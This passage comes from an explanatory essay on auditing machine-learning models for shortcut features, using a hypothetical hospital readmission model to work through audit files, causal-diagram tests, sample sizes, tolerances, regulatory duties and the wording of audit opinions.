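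The proofs are also slow. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Computing 64 tokens took 0.095 seconds and proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that run in parallel. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offers such proofs, and concluded that they still need research before anyone can use them with the largest models.

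However, an auditor needs proofs for only a sample of decisions. At the slower speed, proofs for 200 decisions would take a little over eight hours. The company would have to commit to its model and record its answers before learning which decisions the auditor had picked.

Other proofs cover training. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) can prove that a stated training procedure produces a given tree-based model from a committed dataset. With 100 trees, on three standard datasets, this took 19 to 93 minutes and sent 52 to 154 gigabytes between the two parties. A lender could use such a proof to show that it had trained on the dataset it gave the auditor. The proof would not show that the records were accurate, or that a correlation in them would last. The resources needed rise steeply for larger models, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training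 as substantially harder than proving a single answer.

### When to test again

Some changes to a deployed system invalidate an earlier finding, while others leave most of it intact. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists model updates, revised prompts, new kinds of request and changed review procedures among the reasons to reopen an evaluation. It adds that auditors can often reuse their task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about the parts that stayed the same. For shortcuts, this suggests dividing the changes as follows.

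| What changed | Findings that lapse | Findings that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, even after retraining on the same data | Everything about which features the model relies on | The account of why a feature predicts the outcome |
| Cropping, resizing or the prompt | Reliance of the whole system | Tests run directly on the model file |
| The alert threshold | Error rates; how often a feature changes a decision | Effects on the raw score |
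| The patients, scanners or hospitals | Accuracy and stability | Reliance, for inputs like those already tested |
| Treatment or referral policy | Why a feature predicts the outcome | Reliance, for inputs like those already tested |
| What staff use the score for | Whether relying on the feature is acceptable | The measurements themselves |

A developer knows when it has changed the weights, so a regulator can require it to announce the change. But when a clinic buys a new scanner, nobody may think to announce it. The hospital therefore has to monitor how many X-rays come from each machine, how many carry a tag, and how the average score changes. It should also monitor the rate of overrides. Accuracy takes longer to measure because the correct diagnosis may arrive weeks later.

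Monitoring produces false alarms. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. When an alarm occurs, auditors should therefore test the affected finding before withdrawing it.

After an update, the auditor can run the same edited X-rays through the old and new versions, so that any difference comes from the models and not from the patients. A small improvement may still not be real. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) studied paired comparisons of this kind for gaps between groups and found that methods that reached firm conclusions more often could also make more errors, including falsely reporting that a gap had narrowed. If the tag's effect on the score falls from 0.07 to 0.05 and the margin of error on the difference is 0.03, the company has not yet shown that the update helped.

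## The evidence an auditor could demand

An auditor can compare a new version of a system with an old one only if somebody kept the old results and the assumptions behind them. An audit file is a dated record of the results and assumptions for one version in one use. A hypothetical case shows what a file could contain and what it would cost.

A company sells five hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned readmission within 30 days. A nurse phones every patient who scores 0.25 or higher. Together the hospitals discharge 20,000 patients a year, and about 20% of them come back. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) note that several real hospitals have introduced similar models for readmission to intensive care, but that these are usually built locally and may not work well elsewhere.

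The company trained its model at Hospital A, where weekend patients tend to be sicker. The auditor therefore suspects that the model uses the day of the week as a shortcut, a problem Vlontzos and colleagues describe. In their example, a readmission model's accuracy drops from 88% at its own hospital to 62% at a partner hospital.

The file has eight items. The labour figures are rough guesses for a case of this size.

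| Item | Who produces it | Data and labour | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use and populations | The company, with each hospital's signature | No data; two days | A purpose too vague for any test to contradict |
| 2. Causal diagram, with reasons for each disputed feature | The company, with doctors and nurses from each hospital | Existing records; two weeks | Missing arrows that ward staff could have supplied |
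| 3. Register of suspected shortcuts, and how the company compiled it | The company; the auditor adds to it | Incident reports and sample records; three weeks | A long list of features that nobody seriously suspected |
| 4. Results by site | The hospitals supply outcomes; the auditor does the analysis | 1,000 discharges per hospital; a month, mostly spent getting access | A good average that hides a bad hospital |
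| 5. Negative controls | The auditor | The same records; one week | Good predictions without any clinical information |
| 6. Verified edits | The auditor; clinicians check a sample | 3,000 patients; two weeks | Too many changed decisions, or edits that change the right answer |
| 7. Repairs and retests | The company repairs; the auditor retests | 3,000 new patients; up to a month | Reliance that has moved to another feature or group |
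| 8. Monitoring plan | The hospitals | Continuous outcomes; half a day a week | Alarms that nobody has the authority to act on |

### A diagram that others can dispute

The first item states that the model chooses which adults leaving general medical wards get a phone call. If a manager starts using low scores to send patients home early, the file no longer covers how the hospital uses the model.

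The causal diagram takes longer, and people will argue about it. Suppose the company says it has fixed the weekend problem by deleting the day of admission and retraining. The deployed model no longer receives the day, so changing it in a patient's record has no effect on the score. But the model still receives how many hours each patient waited for a first scan, and a nurse points out that the scanner has fewer staff at weekends. The company's diagram has no arrow from the day to the wait, so the auditor adds one.

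The auditor can now use CAFÉ, Mazhar and Galhotra's test for deleted features. For each patient, the auditor sets the day to a weekend and then to a weekday, recalculates the wait each time, and compares the two scores:

influence = (1/*n*) × Σ |*M*(*x*ᵢ, weekend) − *M*(*x*ᵢ, weekday)|

*M* is the model's score, *x*ᵢ is the record of patient *i*, and *n* is the number of patients. The model passes if the influence is no greater than a tolerance set in advance.

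Mazhar and Galhotra tried this on American census records, with a model that predicts income. After they retrained it without the column for sex, checks that changed only that column showed no influence. CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the original influence remained, mostly because another column recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife.

The 94% depends on an assumption that demographic features can affect family status and employment but not the reverse. Anyone who rejects this ordering can propose another and repeat the test. A check that changes only one column also relies on an unstated causal assumption, that nothing else depends on that column. Mazhar and Galhotra treat the diagram as part of the test's specification and do not claim to discover it from the data.

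In two test networks, adding one false arrow to the diagram made CAFÉ flag many models that did not actually depend on the feature, 93% of them in one network and 80% in the other. Leaving out the arrow to the most influential downstream feature did not hide any failures, because other declared routes remained. But Mazhar and Galhotra did not test diagrams drawn to deceive, and a company has a motive to leave arrows out. The file should therefore explain why the company rejected any arrow that a reviewer proposed.

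The company might also accept the arrow and defend the feature by arguing that a late scan delays treatment, and that late treatment brings patients back. Comparing patients who arrived just before the weekend rota began with those who arrived just after it could test this, since the two groups should be about equally ill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in readmissions from 20% to 22%, the hospitals would need about 6,500 patients in each group, and it would take many years to see that many on Friday evenings. By contrast, Mazhar and Galhotra's largest audit of one feature took 31,200 queries and less than a second on a laptop, once they had fitted the formulas for the downstream features.

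Retraining the model without the waiting time would take much less work. If the retrained model predicts equally well, the company can drop the feature without settling the argument.

### Two hundred suspects

The company could compile the register from incident reports, published failures and suggestions from ward staff, and use a program to propose more suspected cues. If each cue is written as a line of code, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's method, the auditor can run the same code on every new version of the model.

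The auditor then has to decide what to test first. Engineers often set such priorities with failure mode and effect analysis, which scores each possible fault for how often it occurs, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* scores a model that is not robust at 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 and a hardware failure at 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. The product is a crude guide, because a rare fault that kills patients could score 1 × 10 × 5 = 50 and rank below a moderate fault that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Severe faults therefore deserve a test whatever their total.

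A long register creates a statistical problem. Suppose the auditor checks whether the model makes more errors on patients with each of 200 cues, and all 200 are harmless. At the 5% significance level, about 10 will look guilty by chance. (Edits to a table don't have this problem if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because any change in the score is then a real effect of the edit.)

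One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value below 0.00025. This makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/200. It flags that cue and every cue with a smaller p-value, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cues to 5%.

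Retesting flagged cues on new patients also reduces false alarms. Suppose the register contains 20 real shortcuts as well as the 200 harmless cues, and each test detects a real shortcut 80% of the time. The first round flags about 16 real shortcuts and 10 harmless cues. The second confirms about 13 of the 16 and leaves an average of 0.5 false alarms, but the audit has now missed seven real shortcuts. An auditor would do better to use the loose first round to choose which cues to edit directly, and to apply the strict standard only when accusing a model of relying on a shortcut.

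As with the variables that insurers try and then drop, the register should list every test the company ran, including those with unfavorable results.

### Results from each hospital

*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows why the file needs separate results for each hospital. It covers readmission models built at four Boston hospitals in the same health system. Each extra day in hospital multiplied the odds of readmission by 0.981 at Massachusetts General and by 1.013 at Brigham and Women's. Ten extra days would cut the odds by about 17% at the first hospital and raise them by about 14% at the second.

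Both directions are plausible, since sicker patients stay longer but a longer stay also gives people time to recover. Models generally did worse at other hospitals than at the one where they were trained. Reweighting the training patients to resemble those at the other hospital did not help, which suggests that the hospitals differed in more than the mix of recorded patient characteristics.

A model's performance can vary widely between sites even if it works reasonably well on average. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* covered 48 American children's hospitals, and the best model's AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, with a median of 0.73.

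A small hospital may not have enough patients for a useful result. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. Estimating its AUC precisely takes 347 patients, but checking its calibration (whether, for example, 30% of the patients given a risk of 30% do deteriorate) takes 949, of whom about 408 deteriorate. Calibration matters here because the nurses phone patients who score above a fixed threshold.

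Older rules of thumb set a minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for this purpose. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point because the right number depends on the model and the setting. At a 20% readmission rate, a hospital needs 1,000 discharges to reach 200 readmissions. If one of the five hospitals has only 300 discharges, the file should include its result with a wide margin of error and no conclusion.

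The same records can supply a negative control. Suppose Hospital A admits patients evenly through the week, and its readmission rates are 28% for weekend patients and 20% for the rest. A model given only the day of admission will have an AUC of 0.55. Weekend patients there are sicker, which makes the day look like a shortcut. Among patients of equal severity, the AUC should fall to 0.50. If it stays at 0.55, the day carries information that severity does not explain, and the auditor has to find out what it is.

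### No changed decisions in 3,000 pairs

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 patients at random and makes a weekend and a weekday version of each record, with the waiting time recalculated. Clinicians check a sample for impossible combinations, such as a Tuesday admission by the weekend team. The decision about the phone call differs between the two versions for 54 patients, or 1.8%.

The company then drops the waiting time and retrains, and the auditor repeats the test on 3,000 new patients. This time, no decisions change. That does not prove that the rate is zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact upper limit when a study of *n* patients finds no events:

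upper limit = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05, and with 3,000 pairs the limit is 0.0998%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes a shortcut that drug-safety researchers use, called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients had the adverse event, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, which gives 0.1% for 3,000 pairs. The paper adds that a reader should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. That applies here because sloppy edits can also produce 3,000 reassuring results.

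The limit assumes that the pairs are independent. Readmission records often include the same people several times, and if the 3,000 pairs came from 300 patients with ten stays each, they might provide little more evidence than 300 independent pairs, which would raise the limit to about 1%. The limit also applies only to this edit and to patients like those in the sample, so it doesn't show that the model ignores postcodes or that the result would hold at a sixth hospital.

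According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups, but the limit depends on the number of patients in the subgroup. If 150 of the 3,000 patients needed an interpreter, the limit for them is 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 such patients, or about three years of discharges.

### How much reliance is too much?

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the consequences for patients. Riley and colleagues recommend asking clinicians and patient groups to set decision thresholds by weighing benefits against harms, and an auditor could set a tolerance the same way. Suppose one phone call in 20 prevents a readmission, and the hospitals and their patients accept at most one extra readmission a year from the weekend cue. That allows 20 lost calls among 20,000 discharges. Cautiously counting every changed decision as a lost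 call gives a tolerance of 0.1%.

The first version of the model changed 1.8% of decisions, equivalent to 360 patients and 18 readmissions a year, so it fails. The repaired version narrowly passes.

A significance test would answer a different question. Two other hypothetical models show how misleading it can be.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 100,000 | 100 |
| Changed decisions | 12 | 0 |
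| Does the test show reliance? | Yes | No |
| Upper limit on changed decisions | 0.02% | 3% |
| Patients affected per year, at most | 4 | 590 |
| Within the tolerance of 20? | Yes | Not shown |

The auditor has proved that model A relies on the cue, but the effect is too small to matter by the agreed standard. Model B has had less testing and could be far worse. A company that must only show "no significant effect" has a reason to test as few patients as possible. If it must instead show that the upper limit is below the tolerance, testing fewer patients makes it harder to pass.

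An average can also hide greater harm to a small group. In one of Mazhar and Galhotra's simulations, the influence that remained after a repair was 0.076 across the whole population but 0.39 in a group that made up 10% of it. In another, two routes from the deleted feature to the score had effects of +0.53 and −0.50, which nearly cancelled out, so the model might pass a generous tolerance until an update changed one of the routes. If the register has 50 cues and each is allowed to change 0.1% of decisions, together they could change up to 5%, so the auditor should also set a combined limit.

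### After the repair

Mazhar and Galhotra also found a repair that reduced the influence on the whole population by 30% but raised it from 0.07 to 0.28 in a group where it had been small. The retest therefore has to cover groups and cues that passed the first time. It also needs new patients, because the company may have tuned the repair to the old ones.

The hospitals have to run the monitoring, since only they see which patients are readmitted. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration got worse earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. If readmissions fell from 20% to 15%, with similar drops among patients at every level of risk, the AUC could stay the same because it measures only ranking. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would then miss that the model was overestimating almost everyone's risk.

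The phone calls complicate this. If one call in 20 prevents a readmission, patients whose risk would be 40% without a call will be readmitted only about 35% of the time, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk. The monitoring plan has to specify how the hospitals will account for this. It should also identify a person who can switch the model off.

Hospitals tend to start serious monitoring late. *State of the AI* describes a radiology AI programme that was founded in 2019 but began serious monitoring only in spring 2024, with a separate plan and hazard analysis for each algorithm.

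### Three ways to write the duty

Regulators could demand this file under several kinds of law. One kind would require companies to guarantee that their models use no spurious features (here, features whose link with the outcome is unstable or irrelevant to the task). Another would require them to test for known and foreseeable shortcuts. A third, like some American proposals for hiring, would require them to explain their models only after someone had shown harm or a disparity between groups.

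| | Guarantee | Duty to test | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company prove compliance? | No; one undiscovered feature would break it | Largely; an auditor can repeat the tests | Partly; some explanations can't be tested |
| Cost | No upper limit | Moderate and predictable; grows with the register | Low until someone complains, then high |
| Room for box-ticking | Large; companies can define "spurious" narrowly and sign | Large if companies choose their own tests | Large if a plausible story is enough |
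| Fit with general-purpose language models | None | Good for a stated use, poor for the model as a whole | Fair, if somebody notices the harm |

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the European Union's rules for auditing the largest online platforms, directs auditors to adapt their methods to whether the law requires a result or only suitable efforts. A guarantee that a model relies on causal rather than spurious features requires a result that nobody can verify. Honest companies would refuse to sign such a guarantee and careless ones would sign it anyway, so it would mostly be useful in later lawsuits.

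The duty to test is the best of the three as a general rule, provided that "foreseeable" includes shortcuts the company had not thought of. Otherwise companies could limit their liability by not looking for shortcuts. A regulator could publish a list of shortcuts found in similar systems, so that a seller of X-ray software, for example, could not claim that its model's reliance on a hospital tag was unforeseeable. To discourage box-ticking, the auditor could choose some of the tests. The auditor could also plant known shortcuts in copies of the model and count how many the company's procedure finds.

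This takes staff that regulators may not have. NAIC's draft manual for insurance models limits each state to two initial reviews a month and reserves two more slots per review for the insurer's replies. A duty that covered even small tools, such as a clinic's spreadsheet, would overwhelm such a team, so it should start with systems that affect many people or can do serious harm.

The duty to explain is a good second line of defence because it also covers shortcuts that nobody foresaw. But a patient who never got a phone call is unlikely to know that a model was involved, let alone that weekday patients got more calls. The evidence to trigger the duty would therefore have to come from the hospitals' monitoring data.

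All three are harder to obtain for general-purpose language models. Suppose the hospitals replace the readmission model with a language model that reads the discharge letter. It could respond to any phrase, abbreviation or habit of the doctor who wrote it, and nobody can list all of these. Changing "Saturday" to "Tuesday" is easy, but the letter may also mention the weekend team and a specialist who was away until Monday. Mazhar and Galhotra leave text as an open problem because somebody has to decide which other details should change too.

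The hospital can't inspect every feature, but it can edit several thousand letters, compare its sites and set a tolerance for this one task. The developer can't foresee every use. A law could therefore require whoever uses the model for a particular task to test it, and require the developer to give them stable versions and notice of changes.

A clean result for that use would be little evidence about the developer's other products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company, which may run many variants with different filters, tools and permissions. It recommends that audits of the leading AI companies cover the whole organisation. That seems excessive for a shortcut in a hospital tool, where naming the variant audited should be enough.

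### Wording the opinion

The European Commission's rules require auditors of platforms to reach their conclusions with "reasonable" assurance, which means high but not absolute. Auditors must state how large an error they would tolerate and justify the size of their samples. Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, the report must explain why.

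These labels can mislead. The accountancy firm BDO audited the social network X under these rules, and its *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives a negative overall opinion. But BDO says the result would have been "positive with comments" if it had been able to assess 10 provisions that were under official investigation, including the core duties to assess and reduce risks to society. For 14 other obligations, the relevant situation had not arisen, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. An opinion on shortcuts should separate cases where the model failed from cases where the auditor could not tell.

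X was also responsible for developing the benchmarks for its own compliance. In the readmission case, the company should not choose the tolerance, since it could pick one its model already meets.

A sample opinion might read:

> We examined version 4.2 of the readmission model, with the settings and file hashes in Annex A. Five hospitals use it to decide which adults leaving general medical wards receive a phone call. We had access to the model's outputs, the training data and the development records from March to August 2026. We changed the day of admission, and every feature that depends on it according to the diagram in Annex B, in the records of 3,000 randomly chosen patients. No decision changed. With 95% confidence, this edit would change fewer than 0.1% of decisions for patients like these. The hospitals set a tolerance of 0.1% before the test. This conclusion depends on the diagram.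 Annex B records two objections to it and the company's replies. Hospital E had too few readmissions for us to reach a conclusion about accuracy there. Annex C lists the other suspected shortcuts that we tested, with the results. We did not look for shortcuts outside that list. Our conclusion about the day of admission lapses if the company changes the model or its inputs, or if the hospitals change the threshold for a call.

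Diakopoulos similarly expects a strong audit to be clear about its questions, thresholds and sampling limits. The auditor should also say in the opinion how hard they looked for deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a few weeks of testing to continuous verification. It warns that the lower levels may find honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

Some sentences should never appear in such an opinion, however much the company would like them.

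| The opinion must not claim that | Because |
|---|---|
| The model uses no spurious features | The auditor tested a list |
| The model relies only on causal features | The tests show what changes the score, not what causes readmission |
| The model ignores the day of admission | The test limits how often the day changes a decision; the score may still move |
| The model is fair or lawful | Those are separate questions, with their own tests |
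| The model will keep working | Patients, staff and treatments change |
| The company's models are free of this shortcut | The auditor examined one version of one model |

The company will probably want to quote the second paragraph of the opinion in its brochure and leave out the third. BDO forbids anyone to reproduce its report, even in part, without written permission, except where the law requires publication. It also says the report is only for X and the regulators, but an opinion on the readmission model should name the hospitals as intended readers, since they decide whether to keep using the model.
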